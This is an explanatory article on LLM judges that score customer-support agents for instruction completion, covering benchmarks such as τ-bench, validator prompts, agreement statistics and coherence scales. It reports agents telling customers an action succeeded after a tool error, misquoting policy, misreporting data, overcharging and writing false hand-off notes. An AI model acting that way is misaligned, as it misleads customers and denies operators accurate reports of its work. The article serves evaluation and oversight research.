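# LLM Validators for Conversational Agents: Judging Whether Instructions Were Completed

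## How an LLM validator scores a conversation

An LLM validator, also called an LLM judge, is a large language model (LLM) that reads a conversation between another model and a customer and judges whether the other model followed its operator's instructions. It usually returns a verdict of pass or fail, often with scores on a scale and a short written reason. Operators use these verdicts to choose a model to deploy, filter training data or monitor live conversations, because human reviewers are slow and expensive.

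### The conversation under review

The agent is the model that talks to the customer. Its operator, typically a company, writes its instructions in the system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation starts and the customer does not see. The agent can also call tools, which are programs that look up or change records, such as those in a booking system or an order database. The operator's instructions can differ from what the customer wants. For example, a customer may ask for a refund that the instructions forbid, and an agent that follows its instructions will refuse.

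In tests, another language model often plays the customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline this way. The simulated user gets a hidden description of who it is and what it wants, and the agent gets a policy document and a set of tools. In a similar setup described in *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), each party either sends a message, which passes the turn, or calls a tool, and only the caller sees the result. A customer who is told that a booking went through therefore cannot check this during the conversation. The evidence is in the transcript, provided that it includes the tool calls and their results.

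Some of the scoring needs no language model. In a final-state check, a program compares the database after the conversation with the correct result. Yao and colleagues gave a conversation a score of 1 only if the two matched exactly and the agent's messages contained any information the customer needed, such as the amounts 54.04 and 41.64 in a task about returning a water bottle. They also noted that an agent can process a return without the required explicit confirmation and still leave the database in the correct state. Keren and colleagues point out that the end state also doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction. Instructions about how to conduct a conversation often don't affect the database, so a person or a language model has to read the text to check whether the agent followed them.

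### Scoring before and after 2023

For decades researchers scored dialogue systems against answer keys and questionnaires. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) represented a train enquiry as a table of attributes (departure city, arrival city, time range, departure time) and compared the values exchanged in the dialogue with a key. It then combined that success score with costs such as the number of utterances to predict how satisfied users would be. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) still listed task success and efficiency as the two main measures. *MultiWOZ* (2018), a widely used dataset of written service conversations, came with an Inform rate and a Success rate, and measured fluency with BLEU, which scores word overlap with a reference text. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (2021) gives the usual definitions: Inform is the share of dialogues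 in which the last venue offered meets the user's constraints, and Success is the share in which the system has also mentioned every detail the user asked for, such as a phone number. The shift to LLM judges came in 2023, when *LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen) put the context, the response and an optional reference into one prompt and got back scores for appropriateness, content, grammar and relevance in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Weeks later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In 2024, *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk* (Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues) still used word overlap with a reference utterance to decide whether an agent had reached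 each step of its workflow.

In *Large Language Models as User-Agents for Evaluating Task-Oriented-Dialogue Systems*, Kazi, Lyu and colleagues (2024) explain why scoring a conversation against the user's original goal can give the wrong result when the user is simulated. The simulated user sometimes misreads its goal or leaves part of it out, so the agent is marked down for not completing a request that nobody made. The researchers instead had GPT-4 read the dialogue and return 1 if the agent completed everything the user actually asked for, or 0 if it did not, with written feedback.

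### What goes into the prompt and what comes back

A validator sees only what a program pastes into its prompt, usually the agent's instructions, the customer's goal, the transcript, a list of available tools and the tool results. Developers vary what they include. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a validator that judges the same conversation with the full record, without the agent's final message, and with all of the agent's prose removed, leaving only user requests, tool calls and results. To handle long conversations, the prompt for a benchmark called VitaBench, reproduced in *MAS-Gate* (2026), has the validator read ten turns at a time, with two turns of overlap. The validator carries forward a list of scoring points that the benchmark's developers made by breaking down the instruction.

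Sometimes the prompt includes a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten maths questions, with GPT-4 judging each one twice, the second time with the answers in swapped order. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements with the default prompt, in 6 when it had to reason step by step, and in 3 when it was given a reference solution. The test is small and the model is old. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answer it was shown misled it. For a booking conversation, the closest thing to a reference solution is the expected tool call or database entry.

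Validators vary in how much detail they return. The validator in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* returns only a true-or-false verdict on whether the agent completed the task and a confidence between 0 and 1. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) prints a prompt that gives the validator a list of checks. The validator inspects the agent's messages, tool calls and, if available, internal reasoning, and marks each check "success" or "fail" with a brief explanation.

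The result also depends on which program turns the validator's reply into a verdict, and how. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a food-and-drink ordering agent in production. The validator returned three pass/fail bits (intent, brand voice, personalization), each with a reason, and an optional note about a suspected bug. A separate field recorded whether the test run had passed. It changed to fail only when the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded assertion, so a conversation could fail on all three bits and still count as passed.

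### A customer-support validator, field by field

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a sanitized version of a complete validator prompt. The researchers, who work at the business communications company Dialpad, used about 350,000 real support transcripts to build 80 "skills", each a written workflow with its tools and limits, and then 500 test scenarios. Seventeen models played the agent against the same simulated user. Five validators, each running the validator prompt on a different model, scored the results.

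The validator receives the agent's system prompt, the scenario's goal and success criteria, the tools, the full conversation and any findings from a rule-based checker. This input does not identify the model that played the agent. The validator fills in the fields below, and a program then computes the verdict from them.

| Field | Values | What the validator decides | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
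| Task completion | Five labels | Whether the conversation reached the customer's goal and met the success criteria | "success" or either of the two "appropriately" labels |
| Workflow adherence | 1–5 | Whether the agent took the prescribed steps and used the required tools in order | 4 or 5 |
| Tool-use correctness | 1–5 | Whether the tool calls made sense, with correct inputs, and whether the agent claimed actions it never took | None |
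| Guardrail compliance | 1–5 | Whether the agent refused forbidden requests, protected private data and checked identity | 4 or 5 |
| Communication quality | 1–5 | Whether the agent was brief and natural, without repetition, and asked one question at a time | None |
| Resolution efficiency | 1–5 | Whether the number of turns suited the task | None |
| Hallucinated action | True or false | Whether the agent claimed a real-world action with no successful tool call behind it | False |
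| Explanation | 2–4 sentences | Which turns support the scores | None |

Three of the five outcome labels are "success", "partial" and "failure". "Partial" never leads to a pass. The other two are "appropriately_transferred", which means the agent correctly handed the customer to a human, and "appropriately_out_of_scope", which means the scenario had no solution and the agent correctly said so. An agent can pass with either of these two labels without giving the customer what they came for.

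The hallucinated-action flag covers only claims of completed effects, such as having sent, updated or cancelled something. Telling the customer that they are being connected with a representative counts only if the agent has a transfer tool, because otherwise a transfer is just something the agent says. Laskar and colleagues class a tool call that visibly fails as a tool-use error, not a hallucinated action. But if the agent then reports success, the flag should be true under the definition, because no successful call supports the claim. A validator could still get this wrong by applying the exclusion for failed calls.

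Laskar and colleagues also added a fairness rule that the validator should judge the agent only on information the agent could see in its instructions or in tool results. If a success criterion depends on a fact that never appeared there, the validator should not penalize the agent on workflow or tool use. It must still base the completion label on the actual outcome and mention the problem in its explanation.

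A scenario that tests no guardrail gets a default score of 5 for guardrail compliance. GPT-5.4, the best agent in the study, averaged 4.68 on this field and 3.51 on workflow adherence. Laskar and colleagues attribute the generally high guardrail scores to the rarity of outright violations, but the default must also raise them.

The rule-based checker verifies only that the agent called every required tool, that it recovered from any call to a tool it did not have, and that the conversation ended. A conversation that fails any of these checks cannot pass. The small open model Ministral-8B met the checker's conditions in 86.8% of conversations, but the five validators passed only 10.8% on average. Most of the gap presumably reflects skipped steps or claims by the agent that the checker cannot detect. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show how many of the failures reported by the validators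 were real.

### An invented clinic call

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A clinic uses an agent to book appointments and gives it five instructions:

1. Ask for the date of birth before opening the patient's record.
2. Ask about allergies.
3. Read the cancellation rule word for word.
4. Ask one question per turn.
5. Book with the booking tool and read back the time.

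A patient asks for a check-up. The agent asks for the date of birth, receives it and opens the record. In its next turn, it asks whether the patient has any allergies and whether mornings or afternoons suit better. The patient mentions penicillin, prefers mornings and accepts a slot on Tuesday at 10:20. The clinic's rule reads: "Cancellations with less than 24 hours' notice incur a $40 fee." The agent instead tells the patient to let the clinic know a day ahead, or there will be a small charge. It then calls the booking tool, which returns an error because the slot is no longer available. The agent tells the patient, "You're booked for Tuesday at 10:20." The patient thanks the agent and leaves.

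A validator with the Dialpad prompt might plausibly return this:

```json
{
  "task_completion_success": "failure",
  "workflow_adherence": 2,
  "tool_use_correctness": 2,
  "guardrail_compliance": 5,
  "communication_quality": 4,
  "resolution_efficiency": 5,
  "hallucinated_action_detected": true,
  "explanation": "The booking tool returned an error, but the agent then said 'You're booked'. It paraphrased the cancellation rule instead of reading it out. It also asked about allergies and preferred times in the same turn."
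}
```

The conversation fails three of the conditions for a pass: the outcome label, workflow adherence and the flag. The guardrail score is 5 because the agent checked the date of birth before it opened the record. The double question lowers the communication score by one point but does not affect the verdict unless the validator also treats the clinic's fourth instruction as part of the workflow, which the prompt neither requires nor rules out.

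The rule-based checker would pass this call because the agent invoked the booking tool and the conversation ended. It doesn't verify that the booking succeeded. A final-state check would fail the call because the database holds no appointment for Tuesday at 10:20. If the slot had still been free, the final-state check would have passed the call despite the paraphrased rule and the double question. The validator's verdict would then probably have depended on whether it scored workflow adherence as a 3 or a 4.

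The validator needs the tool result just as much. Without that line of the transcript, the call looks like a pleasant, successful booking, and a validator could reasonably pass it.

### Checking the verdict

To measure how often a validator is right, researchers compare its verdict on each conversation with a reference label, a verdict they treat as correct. The label comes from human reviewers or a final-state check. Kazi and colleagues had four people score 50 dialogues, took the majority verdict and discussed ties until they agreed. For the ordering agent in *Catching One in Five*, an analyst read whole conversations with their tool calls and recorded a problem only if it recurred across several test rounds, families of test scenarios or locales.

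A false pass is a conversation that the validator passes but the reference label fails, as when a validator accepts the clinic call. A false fail is a conversation that the validator fails but the reference label passes. Whether a verdict is an error can depend on the source of the label. Suppose the booking works in the clinic call, but the validator fails the call because of the paraphrased rule. That verdict is a false fail if the label comes from a final-state check, but it is correct if the label comes from a reviewer who holds the agent to all five instructions.

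The simplest summary is the share of conversations on which the validator and the reference label agree. It can flatter a validator badly. If 80 of 100 conversations deserve a pass, a validator that passes everything agrees with the reference 80% of the time and detects nothing. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed share of agreement. E is the share expected by chance, given how often each side passes conversations. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance; negative values are possible. Here is an invented test on 100 conversations:

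| | Reference label: pass | Reference label: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Validator: pass | 76 | 14 (false passes) |
| Validator: fail | 4 (false fails) | 6 |

The validator and the reference agree on 82 conversations, so A is 0.82. The validator passes 90% and the reference 80%, so by chance both would pass 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the conversations and both would fail 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. E is therefore 0.74, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. Despite 82% agreement, the validator missed 14 of the 20 bad conversations.

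The same correction affects real comparisons between two validators. In the Dialpad study, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 91.6% of conversations, while Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B agreed on 83.6%. The two pairs' kappas are closer, at 0.647 and 0.598. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both mark the great majority of conversations as failed, so they would agree about 76% of the time by chance, compared with about 59% for the other pair.

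For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a gap between 1 and 5 as a worse disagreement than a gap between 4 and 5. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, reports agreement with human annotators as an unweighted kappa of 0.68 for task success and a weighted kappa of 0.53 for dialogue quality. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". These cutoffs are a matter of opinion, and kappa also depends on the proportion of passes in the sample, so values from different datasets are hard to compare directly.

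Kappa also gives the two kinds of error equal weight. It would still be 0.31 if the numbers of false passes (14) and false fails (4) in the table above were swapped. The difference would matter to a clinic, because a false fail takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a false pass can leave a patient at the front desk with no appointment.

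## What it means to complete the instructions

A verdict of "task completed" on the clinic call could mean any of four things: the patient got what they wanted, the database ended in the correct state, the agent followed the clinic's procedure, or the agent said it had finished. All four are true in an ordinary successful call, so the differences are easy to miss. Only one is true in each version of the call below.

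| What happens | Patient's goal met | Final state correct | Procedure followed | Agent said it was done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent skips the date of birth and books a slot that the clinic keeps for urgent cases. The call drops before the agent can confirm, but the patient gets an automatic text message and has the check-up. | Yes | No | No | No |
| The patient asks for a Sunday appointment, which the clinic does not offer. The agent never replies, and the database correctly stays unchanged. | No | Yes | No | No |
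| The agent takes every step in order, but the booking tool returns an error. The agent reports the error and offers other times. The patient decides to call back later. | No | No | Yes | No |
| The agent paraphrases the cancellation rule, asks two questions at once, gets an error from the booking tool and says, "You're booked." | No | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, where a flight-booking agent may announce a booking, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outcome from procedure, with the example of an assistant that books a trip successfully but exposes an internal code. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that a final-state check gives an agent that correctly guesses a missing record ID the same score as one that looks it up. The expected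 database state can also differ from what is best for the customer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and got the customer a better result, but failed the test as written.

For an operator, the useful definition of completion is that the agent did everything its instructions required in the conversation. The clinic's instructions cover an outcome (a booking) and several rules of conduct. The patient's goal counts only where the instructions tell the agent to pursue it. The agent's closing message is a claim that the validator has to check. An agent can also avoid every forbidden action and still not complete its instructions. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, includes 165 tasks with at least one explicit prohibition. Over 16 runs of these tasks, the agents respected every prohibition in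 91.2% of attempts but met all of a task's requirements in 66.8%.

Anthropic advises against checking that an agent took specific steps in a specific order, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. This is good advice when the steps are the designer's own guess at a solution, but not when the operator wrote them into the instructions. For example, a clinic's booking agent can search Monday's and Tuesday's slots in either order, but the clinic has a reason for wanting the date of birth before anyone opens the record.

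### Scoring each instruction separately

A validator can avoid one vague overall verdict by judging each requirement by itself. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, split each test task into subgoals, which are plain sentences such as "Agent should enable Wifi." The validator reads the user's task, one subgoal and the record of the conversation, including tool calls. It answers "complete" or "incomplete", which becomes 1 or 0. The agent's progress is the share of subgoals it achieved:

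progress(i, Gᵢ, τᵢ) = (1 / |Gᵢ|) × Σⱼ judge(i, gᵢⱼ, τᵢ)

Here, i is the task, Gᵢ is its set of subgoals, |Gᵢ| is their number, gᵢⱼ is the j-th subgoal and τᵢ is the record of the conversation. Because a validator's answer can vary between runs, Chong and colleagues ran it several times on each subgoal and took the majority vote. SAP's *Source code for agent_inspect.metrics.validator.subgoal_completion*, which implements the method, uses five runs by default. A program turns progress into a pass or a fail by comparing it with a threshold, and a threshold of 1 makes the score all-or-nothing.

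In the original clinic call, the agent asked for the date of birth and about allergies but failed the other three instructions. Its progress is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.4, and its all-or-nothing score is 0.

The choice between the two scores can change which agent looks better. Suppose two agents each handle ten calls. Agent A breaks only the one-question rule, but breaks it in every call. Agent B follows all five instructions in seven calls, and in the other three it asks for the date of birth and gets no further.

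- Agent A: average progress is (10 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.80, and it fully completes 0% of calls.
- Agent B: average progress is (7 × 1 + 3 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.76, and it fully completes 70% of calls.

The clinic would probably prefer agent A, since all ten patients get their appointments. Average progress puts A barely ahead, and the all-or-nothing score puts it far behind. Neither score reflects that a booking matters more than a double question, unless someone adds weights.

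Progress also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the instructions. The clinic's fifth instruction could become three subgoals: call the booking tool, get a successful booking, and read back the time. In the original call, the agent called the tool and read back a time, so its progress would rise from 2/5 to 4/7, or 0.57, even though its behavior is the same. The all-or-nothing score would stay at 0.

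Chong and colleagues saw a mild version of this disagreement on τ²-bench's retail tasks with a simulated user who gave vague answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had almost the same average progress, 0.75 and 0.76. But GPT-4o fully completed 24 of the 25 tasks (96%) at least once in 20 attempts, while GPT-4o-mini completed 22 (88%).

Anthropic recommends partial credit, reasoning that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. This suits developers who want to see improvement, but an all-or-nothing score better fits the definition when deciding whether a particular call was complete. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses both kinds of score on τ²-bench's telecom support tasks, and also reports how often an agent both reached the correct outcome and passed every applicable check on procedure. A standard agent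 did both in 17.5% of 160 runs, and an agent with step-by-step guidance in 56.2%.

Human annotators checked Chong and colleagues' majority verdicts for four agent models on two datasets, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. Each of the eight kappa values is based on only 27 to 42 subgoals from nine or ten conversations. The researchers also counted an annotator's "ambiguous" as agreement with the validator, which inflates the values. The two lowest, 0.60 and 0.71, come from conversations in which GPT-4.1 was both agent and validator, though this may be chance given the small samples.

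The wording of the validator's prompt also matters. Under Chong and colleagues' prompt, a subgoal is incomplete if the record shows no relevant tool call, whatever the agent told the user. That rule would help with a clinic agent that never tried to book. The prompt also instructs the validator to disregard differences in style and syntax, so a clinic that used it would have to add that the cancellation rule must be worded exactly. The validator can't check a database change that the record doesn't show, however the prompt is worded.

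### Successes that broke the rules

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often an agent reaches the correct final state by breaking its instructions. They call this "corrupt success". They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task, with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user. GPT-5 was also the validator. It received the policy, the task's expected result and the full transcript, and had to name the turn in which any violation occurred.

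A run that τ-bench scored as a success kept that score only if it also passed six checks. Each check returns 1 or 0 and the program multiplies the results, so a single 0 disqualifies the run.

| Check | What must hold | A violation in the airline runs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions follow the rules | Mistral changed a flight's destination, which the policy forbids |
| Policy faithfulness | The agent describes the rules correctly | Kimi told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that did not exist |
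| Execution consistency | The agent's claims match its tool calls | A customer agreed to a transfer, and Mistral never made the call |
| Data faithfulness | The agent reports tool results correctly | Kimi gave a departure time of 5:00 PM for a flight that left at 11:00 PM |
| Intent adherence | The agent respects the customer's stated choices | A customer agreed to pay $69, and Mistral charged $209 |
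| Question fulfilment | The agent answers every direct question or explains why not | GPT-5 transferred a customer without answering a pending question |

Cao and colleagues also had the validator check tone, privacy and whether the agent used the right account. They left these checks out of the calculation because all three agents had perfect scores on them.

Success rates fell for every agent. The last two columns of the table use a stricter measure, introduced by Yao and colleagues, that counts a task as completed only if all four attempts succeed.

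| Agent and domain | Success rate | After the six checks | Successes disqualified | All four attempts succeed | After the six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Kimi, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
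| Mistral, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

In retail, the checks also reversed a ranking. Mistral beat Kimi on τ-bench's own score and lost to it once violations counted.

The agents failed in different ways. In the airline runs, 35% of GPT-5's violations were actions that the policy did not allow. Nearly half of Kimi's were false statements about the policy, and Mistral's most common fault was misreporting data. In one GPT-5 run, a customer claimed to be a Gold member. The agent's lookup returned "regular", but it transferred the call with a note that described the customer as a Gold member. The violation looked harmless because the database was unchanged, as the test required, but the note would have given the next person to handle the case a reason to offer compensation that the customer wasn't entitled to.

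Cao and colleagues checked the validator in three ways. For violations that involve an unnecessary or forbidden action, a program compared the agent's actions with the expected ones and confirmed 60 of 67 verdicts of one type and 155 of 171 of the other. Human reviewers confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen verdicts on other types of violation. They then read all 131 airline runs that the validator had disqualified and confirmed 124 of the disqualifications. The mistakes included treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as a contradiction, and counting it against the agent when the simulation had cut the conversation short.

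These checks show that the violations GPT-5 reported were mostly real. They provide little evidence about violations it missed, because nobody systematically reviewed the runs it had cleared. Correcting the known mistakes would raise GPT-5's airline score by only about one percentage point, while counting missed violations would lower the scores by an unknown amount. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations along with those of its two competitors, which might have helped its ranking.

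The size of the problem also depends on which rules count. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, applied coded rules to the tool calls of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Most of the model's successful runs broke none of the rules. The tasks differ from τ-bench's, but so do the rules. Yu's cover only the agent's tool calls, while Cao and colleagues also count what the agent says. In their study, a misquoted baggage allowance disqualifies a run just as a $140 overcharge does. They acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk.

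Newer agents may also be better at the simpler parts of a procedure. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), agents had to follow banking rules, such as checking identity before disclosing information. In 144 episodes that tested the order of steps, three of the four setups produced no violations and the fourth produced five. About one episode in ten still broke some conduct rule, so a correct outcome still doesn't guarantee that the agent followed the procedure.

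### Cases that a simple definition gets wrong

A correct refusal usually leaves the database unchanged, and so does an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) counts 5 such tasks among the 115 in retail. Refusal is the correct response in many of these tests, which *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) gives as a reason for choosing τ²-bench. In one of Cao and colleagues' runs, Mistral agreed to cancel a ticket when the policy did not allow it, but passed because the conversation ended before it acted. Validators can also err in the opposite direction, as when GPT-5 marked one correct refusal as a violation and misread another as an approval. The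 validator's prompt therefore has to state which requests the agent must refuse and that a correct refusal is a pass. It should also require evidence that the agent looked up the relevant facts and told the customer no.

Transferring the customer to a person can be the right ending or a way to avoid the work. *Concordat* (2026) tests an agent that mostly cannot use tools that change records until the customer has said yes. With the model Haiku, this agent failed 13 runs that a standard agent passed. In 11 of them, the restricted agent transferred the customer after repeated refusals, while the standard agent broke the rule by making the change. Scoring by outcome therefore favored the agent that behaved worse in those 11 runs. But a transfer can also be a mistake. Kimi transferred one customer after looking at the wrong reservation and never found the right one. GPT-5 called the transfer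 tool for a customer who had said they did not want a transfer under any circumstances. A prompt needs to specify when a transfer is allowed or required, what the agent must do first, and that the note it passes on must be accurate.

Customers also change their minds. Suppose the clinic's patient hears about the $40 fee and says, "Leave it, I'll call back." An agent that stops there has done its job, but a final-state check that expects an appointment will fail it and pass an agent that books anyway. *Concordat* makes the same point about flight changes, where a score based on the outcome is the same whether the customer agreed to the change or objected.

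Customers can also change what they are asking for during a conversation. In one of GPT-5's airline runs, a customer wanted to cancel a ticket, then to move it, then to add insurance. The agent correctly refused all three and offered a new booking, which the policy allowed and the customer accepted. The run could pass only if the database was unchanged, so it would have failed if the agent had completed the booking. It passed only because the simulated user ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed the booking, before the agent could make it. The prompt should tell the validator to judge each action against what the customer wanted when the agent took it, and to fail any action the customer had already called off.

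Some instructions don't apply to every conversation. Suppose the clinic adds a sixth instruction to ask for a guardian's name if the patient is under 18. The original caller is an adult. Scoring the new instruction as 1 would raise progress on that call from 0.4 to 0.5, and scoring it as 0 would lower progress to 0.33. *PolicyGuide* leaves out checks that don't apply, which would keep progress at 0.4. The Dialpad prompt gives an untested guardrail a default score of 5, which is closer to scoring it as 1. A validator needs a "not applicable" value and should be told to name the fact that determines whether an instruction applies, such as the patient's date of birth. It also needs a separate "unknown" value, which Anthropic recommends for cases where the validator lacks information. For example, if the agent never asked for the date of birth, whether the guardian rule applied can't be determined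 from the transcript.

If the clinic adds "Never quote fees," the agent can't obey this and also read out a cancellation rule that mentions $40. Under an all-or-nothing score, it fails every call. The operator has to state in the prompt which instruction takes priority. If the operator hasn't decided, the validator should report the conflict rather than resolve it, because it may prioritize a different instruction from one call to the next. Anthropic's test for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and here they might not. Instructions can also conflict with the scoring. Anthropic describes tasks by the evaluation group METR in which agents were told to reach a certain score but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions got lower marks.

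The last difficulty is a requirement that the operator never wrote down. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, leaving several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), then wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task. They checked the outputs with Python scripts and LLM validators, and on a sample the LLM validators agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

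Models often guessed what the prompt left out. In 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for formatting requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. When a developer moved to a newer version of the same model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the tasks were not conversations with tools, so the exact figures may not hold for a booking agent today. But a validator faces the same problem, because an agent may spend months telling patients to arrive ten minutes early, then stop after a model update without breaking any instruction.

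A validator should not fail the agent for missing something the operator wanted but didn't write down, and its prompt should say that only written instructions affect the verdict. The prompt can also ask for a separate list of things the operator might have wanted, which a person can review and turn into instructions. But adding instructions can make the agent less likely to follow each one. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama.

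## What a coherence score measures

Many validators score coherence as well as completion. Coherence is about how the turns of a conversation fit together. King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, split it into two criteria. An agent is locally coherent if each of its turns follows logically from the messages before it, stays on task and doesn't repeat what came earlier. It is globally coherent if its turns together steer the conversation towards solving the user's task, which includes asking for missing details and closing the conversation properly. A scale from 1 to 3 combines them:

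- 3: both criteria hold
- 2: only one holds
- 1: neither holds

The scale comes from Kazi and colleagues, whose global criterion requires the conversation to progress step by step towards the user's initial goal. A developer can't tell from a score of 2 which criterion failed, and an agent that repeats itself needs a different fix from one that never starts the task. Recording two yes-or-no answers, one for each criterion, is more useful.

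The score also depends on what the validator can read. The original clinic call deserves a 3 based on the messages alone, but the score could drop to 1 if the validator also reads the tool result, because "You're booked" then comes right after an error and the conversation ends without an appointment. The paraphrased cancellation rule and the double question probably don't affect the score in either case, because they don't make the call hard to follow.

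### Fluency and naturalness

Fluency concerns only the language, so a fluent sentence can have nothing to do with the question. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, had three people read 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They found no fluency faults but some incoherent dialogues. The LLM validators of the time were poor at spotting these, and their coherence scores correlated with the human verdicts at 0.27 at best. In the study by Kazi and colleagues, automatic coherence scores for the booking systems were higher than human ones, averaging 2.54 to 2.60 compared with 2.02 to 2.16. Both results are now mostly of historical interest.

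Some newer prompts still mix the two ideas. The "coherence" prompt in *Model vs. User* (2026) scores a response from 1 to 100 and mentions grammar in every band, up to "excellent grammar" at the top. This is a reasonable way to catch garbled output, but a short, well-formed reply can reach the top band, so "You're booked for Tuesday at 10:20" would score very well whether or not the booking existed.

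Naturalness has at least two meanings. King and Flanigan use it for how easy an agent is to understand and talk to, while Kazi and colleagues use it for how human the agent sounds. A clear but obviously robotic agent would score well only under the first definition. GPT-5 scored low on naturalness in Dialogue-SWEBench, partly because it repeated parts of its system prompt to the user and often failed to close the conversation correctly. Closing the conversation correctly is also part of global coherence, so the two scores partly overlap.

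People find these qualities hard to rate too. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), a project on training medical students, pairs of annotators rated 12 dialogues for naturalness, fluency and coherence. Their agreement was close to zero on all three. Twelve dialogues are too few to support a firm conclusion, but an operator should check that two people can apply a coherence scale consistently before testing a validator on it.

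### Coherent or not, complete or not

Suppose the clinic has another agent that only moves appointments. Its instructions are to check the date of birth, move the appointment with the booking tool and state the new time. A patient with a Tuesday appointment asks to come on Thursday instead. Here are four invented versions of the conversation:

| Coherent | Complete | Conversation | Coherence score |
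|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent asks for the date of birth and gets it. It says, "Thursday at 9:00 is free. Shall I move you?" The patient agrees and the tool makes the change. The agent says, "You're now booked for Thursday at 9:00." | 3 |
| Yes | No | The agent says, "Thursday at 9:00 is free. Shall I move you?" The patient agrees and the tool makes the change. The agent says, "You're now booked for Thursday at 9:00." It never asks for the date of birth. | 3 |
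| No | Yes | The agent asks for the date of birth and gets it. It says, "We have free parking. What is your date of birth?" The patient repeats it. The agent then offers Thursday at 9:00, the patient agrees, the tool makes the change and the agent states the new time. | 2 |
| No | No | The agent asks for the date of birth and gets it. It says, "We have free parking. What is your date of birth?" The patient repeats it. The agent says, "Glad I could help. Goodbye." | 1 |

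The call without an identity check is the shortest and smoothest of the four, but it could let a stranger move someone else's appointment. The rambling call still scores 2 because the agent books the patient for Thursday, which meets the global criterion. It is hard for a conversation that completes its task to score 1.

### How well validators score coherence

In Dialogue-SWEBench, agents fix software problems by talking to a simulated user. King and Flanigan took 500 real problems, replaced each full description with a vague opening question and left the agent to ask for the details. Software tests check whether the fix works. A validator running on Gemma 4 31B scores naturalness and coherence, each from 1 to 3.

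To check the validator, people rated 360 dialogues, 30 from each of 12 agents (four models, each in three designs). The weighted kappa between the validator and the human ratings was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. King and Flanigan say coherence scored lower partly because the logical flow of an entire dialogue is hard to assess.

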